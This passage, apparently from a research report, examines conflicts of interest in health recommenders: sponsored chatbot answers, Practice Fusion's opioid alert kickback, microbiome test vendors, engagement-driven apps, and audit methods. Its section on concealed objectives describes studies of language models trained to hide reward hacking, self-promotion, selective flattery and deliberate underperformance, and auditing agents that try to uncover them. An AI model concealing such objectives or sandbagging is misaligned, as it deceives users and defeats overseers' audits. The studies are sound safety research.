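The experiments put the sponsor's interest into the model's instructions. The large chatbot companies say they keep advertising out of the answers. According to Qiu and Mei, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot place labelled ads below their replies, Google also places them within its AI search summaries in some markets, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. These policies cover the ads that chatbot companies sell, but a wellness company that carries no ads could still tell its own coach to prefer the company's blood test.

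OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI says on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate language model interprets the chat and suggests possible ads. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

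OpenAI has narrowed its rule on health ads. It originally announced that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its help page now excludes ads from conversations about personal health and mental health, but says some health advertisers may be eligible if they meet strict criteria. TechWyse, a marketing agency, explains in its post *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* that an approved health insurer still could not advertise to someone describing symptoms. In November, WebMD Ignite began offering eligible US hospital groups a ChatGPT advertising service in collaboration with OpenAI, according to Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*.

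Much therefore depends on how OpenAI defines "personal health". Someone who asks for the best knee surgeon in Chicago may be shopping for a service, but probably also has knee pain. *Advertising and large language models*, a medical commentary, raises the question of how companies should label sponsored material in health conversations. The e-book experiment suggests that labels would offer little protection if the answers themselves included promotion.

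*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) covers an analysis by the search-marketing firm SE Ranking of 50,006 commercial prompts in the US, about a quarter of which returned an ad. Search Engine Journal notes that the healthcare prompts were commercial queries and not personal health conversations, so the results cannot show whether OpenAI keeps its rule for those conversations. Testing that would require conversations about symptoms on free accounts, with a record of every ad that appeared. Testing whether ads influence answers would also require comparing replies to the same health questions on accounts with and without ads.

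## Enforcement cases and product studies: vendors' interests in health advice

Experiments can show that a language model favours a sponsor when told to, but not whether companies do this with real users. Evidence about real companies comes mostly from court cases, settlements and studies of products on sale. These cover three kinds of conduct: distorted recommendations, unfair billing (such as making a subscription hard to cancel) and misuse of personal data. Only the first is direct evidence of misaligned advice, because a company can advise people well and still overcharge them or expose their records.

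### Practice Fusion: an opioid maker pays for an alert

The best-documented case of a distorted recommendation involves Practice Fusion, which gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. The company made money from advertising and from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts suggesting tests or treatments for the patient the doctor was seeing. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, and admitted taking a kickback from an opioid manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". According to the department, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later admitted making the payments.

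Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. They dropped an early idea to help doctors check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. By 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion proposed an alert that would serve the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. The targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned Purdue less. A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," because they would explain the return on investment in person.

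Purdue's marketing department paid $959,700 for the project. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. But after a call with Purdue in May 2016, a Practice Fusion employee wrote that the client kept citing "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective. It is very unusual to have both the stated objective and the real one on record.

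The finished product had three steps:

1. An alert asked the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a questionnaire about the pain and how it affected the patient.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, a third alert told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a drop-down menu.

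The menu had nine options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". It named no Purdue product, and doctors were not told that Purdue had paid for it, so a doctor could easily have taken it for a neutral list.

The list was misleading because it presented extended-release opioids as equal to the other options, even for patients with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. In March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they started a patient on opioids, to use immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read this advice while designing the alert and left it out. Purdue's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to be on the menu. Practice Fusion's chief medical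 officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the change.

The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In its first five months it reached 97,000 health professionals. In a presentation in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also reported that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients who received them, the lowest figure for any treatment compared. This does not prove that the drugs worked badly, because doctors may have given them to the patients with the worst pain, but it was a reason to review the alert. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The documents Practice Fusion supplied for Purdue's legal review did not explain the programme's commercial purpose.

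### Whether the alert changed prescribing

*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows the average number of Medicare claims for long-acting opioids per doctor per year.

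| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Practice Fusion's users and the other doctors both prescribed less as the rules on opioids tightened, but the users began below the other doctors and ended above them. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and local trends, Li and Zhou estimate that the users made 5.9% more claims than they otherwise would have in 2016–2018, and 11.6% more in 2019–2021, although the alert stopped early in the second period. They found no significant change in short-acting opioids while the alert was running, as expected if the alert caused the increase.

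Li and Zhou think the doctors had formed a habit. The later difference was about as large among doctors who had moved or changed employer and so had new patients, which counts against the alternative explanation that addicted patients kept returning for prescriptions. The difference was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention, which suggests that some doctors changed their prescribing once they heard about it.

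Doctors were not randomly assigned to Practice Fusion, and those who chose free software may have reacted differently to the new rules. But the two groups had followed similar trends before 2015, so the alert probably increased prescribing. The effect in 2016–2018 was about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year, too small for any doctor to notice in their own work and visible only across thousands of doctors.

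### How the scheme came to light

Federal prosecutors, not doctors, exposed the scheme. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used the software for five years, could not remember seeing the alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Seven Days reports that federal prosecutors in Vermont started looking into medical-records companies after one prosecutor noticed that a software error might have contributed to a woman's death. They first asked Practice Fusion for documents in March 2017, eight months after the alert began running. Miliard's *Allscripts subsidiary Practice Fusion served with grand jury subpoena* describes five more requests between April 2018 and January 2019, and a grand jury subpoena in March 2019. The investigation also covered the software's certification and compliance with privacy law.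 Internal emails proved the scheme, which the menu alone would not have done.

Practice Fusion may have done this often. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes thirteen other alerts that drug companies allegedly paid for to increase sales. The company settled those claims without admitting them and had to let an independent organisation review any sponsored alert before it went live. The government later accused it of failing to meet its oversight obligations. Practice Fusion denied this but paid a further $200,000 in 2022 to end the dispute, the Department of Justice announced. Li and Zhou mention another records company, ModMed, that took kickbacks for recommending a particular pathology laboratory.

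Practice Fusion's software gave advice to doctors, not consumers. Doctors have the training to reject bad advice, but the case suggests that this training protects patients less than one might hope. Consumers using wellness apps lack that training, though they also cannot prescribe opioids. Prosecutors could use the federal kickback law because government health programmes were paying for some of the drugs. That law does not cover supplements that people buy with their own money, so the absence of similar prosecutions of wellness apps is weak evidence of how those apps behave.

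### Companies that test for a problem and sell the remedy

Economic theory predicts that vendors will recommend what they sell. Home tests of the gut microbiome, the bacteria and other microbes in the intestine, are a good test of this. The customer posts a stool sample and receives a report on what is wrong and what to do about it. The business model predates these tests. *Negotiating the boundary between medicine and consumer culture* examined the websites of nine companies that sold gene-based nutrition tests in 2007 and 2008. One of them, Interleukin Genetics, made most of its money from consumer products and had a partnership with the owner of the Nutrilite supplement brand.

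Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, counted 31 companies selling microbiome tests in 2023. Nearly half also sold supplements and recommended specific ones in customers' results, according to Today's Dietitian. The Biocodex Microbiota Institute puts the share selling supplements at 45% and adds that companies advise customers to keep testing to monitor their progress. Only 12 of the 27 US companies said they used laboratories that met federal standards. The university's *DTC Microbiome Testing Companies* (2024) explains that the researchers searched the web repeatedly over three years and relied on what companies said about themselves. They could therefore have missed recommendations that appear only after a customer has paid.

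These figures measure how many companies have a conflict of interest, not how often it changes their advice. Opticians have a similar conflict because they test people's eyes and then sell them glasses, and most customers are happy with this. But customers can tell whether their glasses work, and a second optician would probably give them a similar prescription.

Microbiome tests fail the second of these checks. Scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent seven companies three identical samples each, all from one batch of stool. The results varied about as much between companies as they normally do between patients, and the companies also interpreted the customer's health differently (AGA's *Direct-to-consumer microbiome tests prove wide variability* (2026)). Because the results are this unreliable, a company can find a problem in almost any sample without lying.

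GenomeWeb's *Buyer Beware* quotes Scott Jackson, a microbiologist, as saying that what companies find wrong with a customer's microbiome "happens to complement the product that they also sell". His suspicion is an informed opinion, but he hasn't measured the effect, and poor laboratory methods could produce contradictory results without any commercial motive. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send the same samples to many companies, since seven are too few, and check whether those that sell supplements find more problems that supplements are supposed to fix.

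The advice can do harm whatever the vendor's motive. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Gut Check* reports doctors' accounts of parents who put children on very restrictive diets because of test results, and of a patient who attempted a faecal transplant at home. Most of the companies selling these tests have never sought US Food and Drug Administration approval for them, mainly because they do not have to.

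### Cases about billing and data

Noom, a weight-loss app, agreed in 2022 to pay $56 million in cash and $6 million in subscription credits to settle a class action. Customers said that cheap trials had turned into expensive subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The case shows that Noom's interests conflicted with those of customers who wanted to leave, but not that its advice about food was bad.

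Practice Fusion had also faced a privacy case before the opioid settlement. According to Miliard, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of asking patients to review their doctors and publishing the reviews without hiding details that identified the patients, who often did not know that others would see what they wrote. In 2016 the company accepted a 20-year privacy order in the case, which did not concern the patients' medical treatment.

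Such cases do not show that health companies generally put their own interests first when they give advice. A company that misleads people about subscriptions or privacy may well be more willing to mislead them about their health, and Practice Fusion did both, but one company is not enough to establish a pattern. Regulators also bring more cases about billing and data than about advice, partly because they can compare a charge or a disclosure with what the company promised, while proving that advice is distorted requires knowing what good advice would have been.

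### Streaks, scores and alerts

Many apps and devices give users a daily score, count the days they meet a goal, or warn them about unusual readings. These features help some people and distress others. Rosman and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, surveyed 172 people with an irregular heartbeat, about half of whom used a wearable. One in five of the wearable users reported intense fear and anxiety in response to heart rhythm alerts.

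Calorie counters are a particular concern for people with eating disorders. In a 2017 survey of 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder, Levinson, Fewell and Brosof found that about three-quarters had used the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal, and that 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their illness at least somewhat. Patients' accounts deserve attention, but people already preoccupied with calories are also more likely to download a calorie counter, so the survey cannot show how many would have been well without the app.

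Overtraining is a similar risk, because a streak gives people a reason to exercise when they are ill or injured. The Apple Watch shows daily activity as three rings, and for years a day in bed with flu could end a streak of several hundred days. In 2024 Apple began letting users pause their rings for a day or longer without losing the streak.

None of this proves that the vendor's objective conflicts with the user's. A company that cared only about its users could still design a feature that helps most of them and hurts a few, just as doctors prescribe drugs with side effects. It could also make a mistake. A company interested only in engagement could build a streak feature that harms nobody.

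The vendor's response to evidence of harm is more informative, but only if fixing the problem goes against the vendor's interests. Apple's pause is good for users who need rest, but it is probably good for Apple as well, since people who lose a long streak may stop wearing the watch. A company could therefore make this change either to put users first or to keep them. It would be more telling if a calorie-counting app discouraged logging by a user whose entries suggested an eating disorder, because the company would be giving up engagement to protect that person.

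### Marijn Sax's argument about manipulation

The philosopher Marijn Sax argues in *Optimization of What?* (2021) that popular for-profit health apps are prone to manipulate their users because of how they make money, a more basic problem than any particular feature. Whether they sell subscriptions, advertising, extra features or data, they all earn more when they have more active users, so they constantly run experiments to find out what keeps people in the app. Sax calls such an app an optimisation system, and it optimises engagement. University researchers have also used engagement as a reward signal, but Sax's concern is with companies that profit from it.

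Sax counts an influence as manipulation only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | Sax's evidence about health apps |
|---|---|
| The influence is intentional | Companies deliberately design and adjust the whole app. Job adverts for Headspace, a meditation app, sought people to run experiments and increase growth, engagement and revenue |
| It serves the company's ends and disregards the user's true interests, or takes them into account only as a means | More time in an app does not reliably make people healthier, and can harm users with eating disorders |
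| It targets traits that the company can exploit | Experiments reveal which prompts work on which users, and almost everyone wants to be healthy |
| The company does not announce it | MyFitnessPal's blog carried advertising that looked like health articles, such as a yoga teacher's account of her day that promoted skincare products |

Sax acknowledges that the first two conditions describe most of commerce. A billboard might meet all four, but it shows everyone the same message, while an app can identify each user's weaknesses over months and send a notification at the right moment. Sax also rejects the argument that an app is acceptable because many of its users get healthier. If the company is pursuing engagement, their better health is a by-product that it would sacrifice if the two conflicted.

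The evidence for this is fairly thin. Job adverts show what a company wanted from its staff, and Sax says they suggest rather than prove how Headspace works. An analyst hired to increase retention might do so by improving the meditations. Sax's book *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021) also stresses that for-profit health apps are not always manipulative.

A better reply is that many users want this pressure. They install a running app because they know they won't run otherwise. They want it to nag them, and they choose one with streaks because they hate to lose one. The app exploits a weakness, but at the user's request. On Sax's own account, manipulators work by stealth because they expect that the target would not fully cooperate if asked, whereas these users have already agreed. If the app also has to keep them satisfied so that they renew their subscriptions, its pursuit of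 engagement may serve them quite well.

This reply works for the person who asked for help with running and is getting it. It works less well when the app then uses the same weakness to sell headphones, or to keep a subscriber who now runs happily without it, since the user never asked for that. It also fails for people whom the nagging harms. One user of Reframe, an app for drinking less, called an email from the company "incredibly manipulative and irresponsible". Naked Capitalism's *For Health Apps, Questions Over Privacy and Efficacy* (2025) reproduces the company's response to the news outlet Undark, in which the company pointed to its many favourable reviews and accepted that some people would feel differently. Both could be right, because an email that encourages most recipients may still hurt someone who is having a bad week.

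Sax therefore objects most to apps that pursue engagement "systematically and indiscriminately", and notes that a company could use the same data to decide which users to leave alone. Outsiders could check whether a company does this. If its app sends fewer prompts to people who have met their goals or seem distressed, even though more prompts would keep them using it, the company is putting those users' interests ahead of engagement.

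## Audit methods that could show whose objective is pursued

Finding out whether an app leaves contented or distressed users alone requires comparing the prompts it sends to different people. Anyone with a few accounts can begin this simple audit, but other audits need the company's logs, its source code or the power to assign its users at random. Researchers have developed six methods that could help, and each misses some conflicts of interest that another would detect.

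### Reading the code, the data and the contracts

The most direct method is to look at what the engineers built:

1. Find the label of each predictive model, the reward signal of each learning algorithm and the period over which the software counts results.
2. Find the weights that combine these quantities, and any rules that reorder the list afterwards, such as a boost for the vendor's own products.
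3. Get the full list of actions the app can recommend.
4. Confirm that members' phones run the same version.
5. Change one element, such as replacing money saved with lives saved, run the software again on the same members and count how many top recommendations change.

This access would fill the gaps in Discovery's white paper, such as how many years of savings the value model counts.

The auditor also needs to check a model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that extra information can improve a model's predictions of a proxy while making its predictions of the real outcome worse. Suppose two members made the same number of claims last year, but one lives next door to a clinic and the other lives two hours away. The member next door can easily see a doctor about minor illnesses, so that member is probably healthier but will probably cost more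 next year. A model that uses distance to the clinic will therefore predict costs more accurately but wrongly rank the healthier member as sicker. An auditor can confirm this only with a measure of health that does not depend on spending, and many companies have none. The paper could examine a medical example because Obermeyer's data record patients' needs as well as their costs.

Code can look as innocuous as Practice Fusion's alphabetical menu, so an auditor should also ask for contracts and internal emails. A language model's code has no line that sets how much weight the sponsor gets. The auditor can read the system prompt and the training material, but has to test the model to learn how they affect its output.

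### Matched profiles that differ in who pays

An auditor without inside access can create two user profiles with the same age, readings and medical history, and change only who pays. If the app gives them different advice often enough to rule out chance, the payer is affecting the advice.

Economists have used this method on doctors. Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, sent two testers to leading hospitals in Beijing to ask for prescriptions for an absent relative. The testers followed a script, varying whether the patient had government insurance and whether he would buy the drugs at the hospital, where doctors' pay often depended on sales, or somewhere else. When doctors stood to gain, their prescriptions cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. They also prescribed unnecessary drugs to 64% of the insured and 40% of the uninsured.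 When doctors had nothing to gain, insurance made no difference.

Without that last result, the 43% would have been ambiguous, because a considerate doctor might prescribe a better, more expensive drug to someone who could afford it. But that doctor would do so wherever the patient bought the drug. An audit of a health app could use the same design. If an app suggests fewer scans to people without insurance, the reason may be to spare them the bill. That reason would not explain an app suggesting more scans only when the clinic belongs to the insurer's own group.

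A medical reason can also look like bias. An app that knows a user is on a Medicare plan can infer that the user is probably over 65 and sensibly recommend more blood pressure checks. Auditors can solve that problem by giving both profiles the same age, but other details are harder to separate from medical need. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, asked ten models how urgently children in an emergency department needed care, then added one phrase at a time to each case. They treated a change caused by race or insurance as potential bias, but did not assume the same for a recent hospital stay or arrival by ambulance, which may be good reasons to see a child sooner.

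Their results also show why the useful comparison in an audit of payers is between two payers, rather than between one payer and a profile that mentions none. Adding that a child had commercial insurance changed the rating given by one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 19.9% of 352 cases, while adding that the child was uninsured changed it in 19.6%. Most of the effect evidently came from adding a phrase at all.

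Aljohani and colleagues took two other precautions that a wellness audit would need. They ran each model five times on the same cases and dropped one model that gave the same answer every time in only 3.7% of cases. They also added symptoms that ought to change the answer, because a model that ignored all new information would otherwise have appeared perfectly fair. A version of Qwen they had trained for this task changed its rating after only 5% of the added phrases about the child's background and circumstances. When they added an active seizure, it rated every case as more urgent, or kept it at the top level if it was already there.

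Larger designs can detect the effects of combined patient characteristics. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a test of Chinese language models on 19 medical cases. The researchers used two options each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, which gave 32 versions of each case. They ran each version 25 times and collected 45,600 responses in total. A design like this could reveal a model that gives worse advice only to people who are both poor and uninsured.

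Matched profiles also allow an efficient statistical test. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied it to a simulated travel agent that earned commission. A simulated traveller considered the same trip twice, once with the agent's sales message and once with a plain list of facts. In 12 of the 143 pairs, the traveller accepted only after the sales message, and in one pair only after the plain facts. The other 130 pairs gave the same result both times, so they provide no evidence about steering. If the message had no effect, the remaining 13 pairs should have split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur by chance about three times in 1,000.

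A second simulated traveller gave a split of 5 to 0, which was not statistically significant because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. An auditor using this test therefore needs at least six pairs whose two results differ, however many profiles it takes to find them.

Liu's test also took the recommended trip as given, so it could show that the message was persuasive, but not that the agent had left out a better trip. In a health app, the recommended action probably matters more than the wording. The test may also be hard to apply in practice, since an app sold only through insurers may have no version for people who pay for themselves.

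### Randomised groups and results for each party

*Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests measuring health improvement as the difference in an outcome between users with and without the recommender, divided by the outcome for those without it. If people choose whether to use the recommender, this measure will count existing differences between those who chose it and those who didn't as a benefit of the recommender. An auditor therefore has to assign users at random to measure the recommender's own effect.

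An auditor would need results for each party to learn whose interests the recommender serves. The user's results could include blood pressure, symptoms, and time and money spent. The insurer's or employer's could include claims, the cost of rewards and how many members renew, and the vendor's could include sales and subscriptions. Burke and colleagues warn that standard datasets for testing recommenders contain little or nothing about parties other than the user, so an auditor would usually have to collect this information.

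Companies already run many randomised experiments, but mostly to see what sells. Liu points out that such a test cannot distinguish honest advice from steering, because a message that persuades people to take a worse option can increase sales as much as one that finds them a better one.

Even a full set of results would show a recommender's effects, not its objective. A walking programme could save an insurer money even if its designers thought only of members' health. An auditor would learn more by giving everyone the same app and randomising the ranking. Half the members would see actions in order of expected health benefit, and the other half would see them in the company's usual order. If the first group became healthier and cost the insurer more, the auditor would know roughly how much health benefit members were losing under the usual order.

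This method needs many people and a lot of time. Even the Illinois trial could not precisely measure how its wellness programme affected spending, and a ranking that slightly favoured the insurer would probably have a smaller effect than a whole programme. The benefits of cancer screening might take a decade to appear.

### Re-evaluating logged decisions

Some questions do not need a new experiment. If an app already makes some of its choices at random, as the bandit algorithms do, an auditor can use its logs to estimate what a different recommender would have achieved. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls the recommender that produced the data the logging policy and the alternative the target policy. The most basic estimate gives each recorded result a weight:

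weight = probability that the target policy would choose the action ÷ probability that the logging policy gave it

Suppose an insurer's app made 10,000 decisions about members who were due for a cancer screening. The figures are invented.

| | Likely to stay with the insurer | Likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Probability of a screening prompt | 50% | 5% |
| Prompts sent | 2,500 | 250 |
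| Bookings after a prompt | 500 | 75 |
| Weight if the target policy prompts everyone | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated bookings if the app prompted everyone | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Prompting everyone would have produced about 2,500 bookings. The people likely to leave responded better to the prompt, but the app sent it to them a tenth as often. Economic theory predicts this pattern for an insurer that does not expect to benefit from their future health. The pattern could have a medical explanation, for example if those likely to leave were younger and at lower risk, so the auditor would have to compare people of similar risk. The same calculation works with insurer costs or vendor revenue in place of bookings.

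The method depends on accurate probabilities. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes a trial of toothbrushing messages in which researchers recorded, for each decision, the information the algorithm had, its version, the probability of sending a message and the random seed, a number that lets someone else reproduce the draw. An auditor can check such records by grouping decisions by their logged probability, as *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) recommends. If the log gives a 30% probability for 1,000 decisions, the app should have sent a message in about 300 of them.

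Companies that did not store the probabilities can try to reconstruct them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a language-model health coach. Its reconstructed probabilities for which tool the coach used differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. Errors of that size can ruin the estimate. If the true probability is 5% and the reconstruction puts it at 20%, each result gets a quarter of the weight it should have.

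Weighting cannot help with an action the app never showed, because there are no results to weight. If the app always shows the highest-scoring action, it has no results for any other action on the list. One solution is to insert a few random choices. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses random insertions in recommendation logs as an outside reference and reports where the ordinary data are too sparse to support a comparison. HeartSteps kept some randomness in its suggestions for a similar reason. In a health app, the random choices would have to come from actions that are safe and suitable for the member.

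### Recovering the weights from conflict cases

An auditor who knows what each action is worth to the user, the insurer and the vendor can use an app's recommendations to infer how much weight each party gets, but only when the parties prefer different actions. If a walk is worth three points more than a quiz to all three, its weighted average score will be three points higher whatever the weights are, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights from seeing the app choose walks, however often it does.

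The table of five actions in the section on economic theory consists entirely of conflict cases, so it makes a good test. Suppose an app gives the user a weight of 0.6, the insurer 0.3 and the vendor 0.1. It doesn't always pick the action with the highest score, but higher scores make an action more likely:

probability of an action = e^(0.5 × its score) ÷ the sum of e^(0.5 × score) for all five actions

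The number 0.5 sets how closely the app follows its scores. The last column shows an invented sample of 10,000 prompts, with about as much random variation as a real one might have.

| Action | Score | Probability | Prompts in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 4.3 | 42.1% | 4,175 |
| Daily walk | 3.2 | 24.3% | 2,456 |
| Expensive therapy | 3.0 | 22.0% | 2,219 |
| In-app quiz | 1.0 | 8.1% | 815 |
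| Vendor's blood panel | −0.7 | 3.5% | 335 |

The auditor sees only the last column and the table of values. An app that served only the user would show the therapy more often than the screening, because the therapy is worth 10 to the user and the screening 8. This app shows the therapy about half as often as the screening, so it must also give weight to someone else's interest. The natural logarithm of 2,219 ÷ 4,175 is −0.63, and the right weights have to reproduce this figure and the corresponding figures for the other actions. A logistic regression, like the one Wu and colleagues fitted to chatbots, finds the weights that fit best.

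| Party | True weight | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.60 | 0.62 | ±0.04 |
| Insurer | 0.30 | 0.32 | ±0.04 |
| Vendor | 0.10 | 0.06 | ±0.07 |

The auditor can be confident that the algorithm gives weight to the insurer's interests, but cannot rule out that it gives none to the vendor's. On this menu, the vendor tends to gain from actions the user dislikes, so the sample mainly shows the balance between the user's weight and the vendor's. Adding an action that benefits both, such as a useful device sold by the vendor, would help the auditor estimate the two weights separately.

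### How large a sample an audit needs

An auditor who only wants to know whether the insurer has any influence can use a smaller sample, by comparing insured profiles with matched profiles that pay for themselves. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent profiles in each group, with one prompt each, is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

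Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of seeing the therapy in the two groups. If the user's weight is 0.9 and the insurer's is 0, the therapy appears in 65% of prompts. Moving 0.3 of the user's weight to the insurer reduces this to 22%, and 17 profiles per group are enough to detect the drop. Moving 0.05 reduces it only to 58%, and detecting that smaller drop takes about 770 profiles per group.

These figures assume that the app chooses partly at random which action to show. If it always showed the action with the highest score, it would show the therapy unless the insurer's weight exceeded 0.17. An insurer weight of 0.05 would then have no effect on what the app showed from this menu, and no sample would be large enough to detect it. The auditor would need members for whom two actions had nearly equal scores.

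The larger weakness is the table of values. If the auditor's figures for the insurer are all double the true values, the insurer's weight relative to the user's will be half what it should be. Medical caution can also distort the result. If the app holds back the therapy until a doctor approves it, the therapy will appear less often, and the auditor will wrongly attribute this to the insurer's influence. Separately analyzing members whose doctors have already approved the therapy would avoid this error.

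An auditor can write the sets of options a chatbot chooses from instead of waiting for them to arise in ordinary use. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports an audit that gave every model the same 3,024 sets of doctors to choose from. It used three types of patient, one of them uninsured, and nine ways of wording the request. The researchers fixed the sets and the plan of analysis before they ran the main tests, so they could not pick the comparisons that produced the most striking results. They also repeated some tests with each doctor's details in reverse order, because language models can respond to the order of information as well as its content.

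### Advice that never appears

A user can show a doctor a screenshot of a bad recommendation, but has no such evidence when the app never makes a good one. A single prompt that leaves out a therapy is also weak evidence. In the simulated app, 78% of prompts are for something other than the therapy, even though it is on the list. An auditor would have to see 13 independent prompts without it before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. For an action that should appear in one prompt in 100, the auditor would need to see 299 prompts without it.

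Even then, the auditor would not know the reason. The company may have left the therapy off the list of possible actions, the weight given to the insurer's objective may have lowered its ranking, or a safety rule may have blocked it. External methods cannot easily distinguish these explanations, and the app's logs may record only what it showed. The auditor needs the list and enough medical information to identify members who clearly should have received the prompt. The auditor can then measure the share of those members who received it, broken down by who pays.

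### Testing a language model for a concealed objective

Training could also give a language model an objective that nobody stated and that its answers do not reveal. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. Teams of investigators who did not know the objective then examined the model with auditing tools, and three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also describes a different experiment, in which investigators who could only send messages to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

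Sheshadri and colleagues turned this into a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator was itself an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could:

1. Chat with the model and give it different system prompts.
2. Write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue.
3. Make the model write the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of conversations it was trained on.
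4. In some versions of the test, inspect or alter the model's internal calculations.
5. Make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse. These rates are generous because one correct guess in ten counted as success, and an auditor who made ten accusations against a company would not be credible if only one were correct.

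Two of the hidden behaviours resemble what a vendor might want. Models that subtly promoted themselves were easy to catch because they did it in ordinary conversations. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and an agent that could only chat with them usually missed this. When the agent could make these models write many user messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with one training method and 14 of 16 with another. Similarly, an auditor using a single ordinary account would probably miss a health coach that favoured a sponsor only for one employer's staff.

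Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest, where no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. The researchers had also planted each behaviour deliberately with a narrow kind of training, which may make it easier to find than a bias that developed by accident.

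For most health coaches, reading the system prompt is probably a better first step than testing for a concealed objective. A company that wants its coach to sell supplements can write that in the prompt, and an auditor with access can read it in a minute. Testing for a concealed objective becomes more useful when the prompt contains no such instruction but the advice is still biased, as with the models that recommended diagnostic tests much less cautiously than medicines.

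### Attempts to test real products

As of late 2026, no research preprint seems to have reported a completed audit of whose objective a commercial wellness recommender pursues. Companies or regulators may have done such audits privately or published them elsewhere.

Researchers have audited related products. *Curbside Chatbots* covers 19 mental health cases and varies whether a clinician, a caregiver or a patient is asking. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) compared AI models' recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and financial firms with official records of quality and misconduct. It also sent 2,010 identical prompts with web search on and off to isolate the effect of searching. A similar comparison with quality records could show whether an insurer's app sends members to worse clinics when the insurer owns them.

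*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt to find out whether consumer health chatbots give different people different answers. The researchers planned to pose as users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination into conversations, but they met five barriers.

| Barrier | What went wrong |
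|---|---|
| Designing questions | Factual questions produced stable answers. Chatbots may start agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs only later in a conversation |
| Simulating users | Nobody outside the company knows whether location, cookies, past chats or the type of subscription affects an answer, and testers cannot always reset an account |
| Running tests at scale | Terms of service, limits on use and software that detects bots restrict automated testing through a browser |
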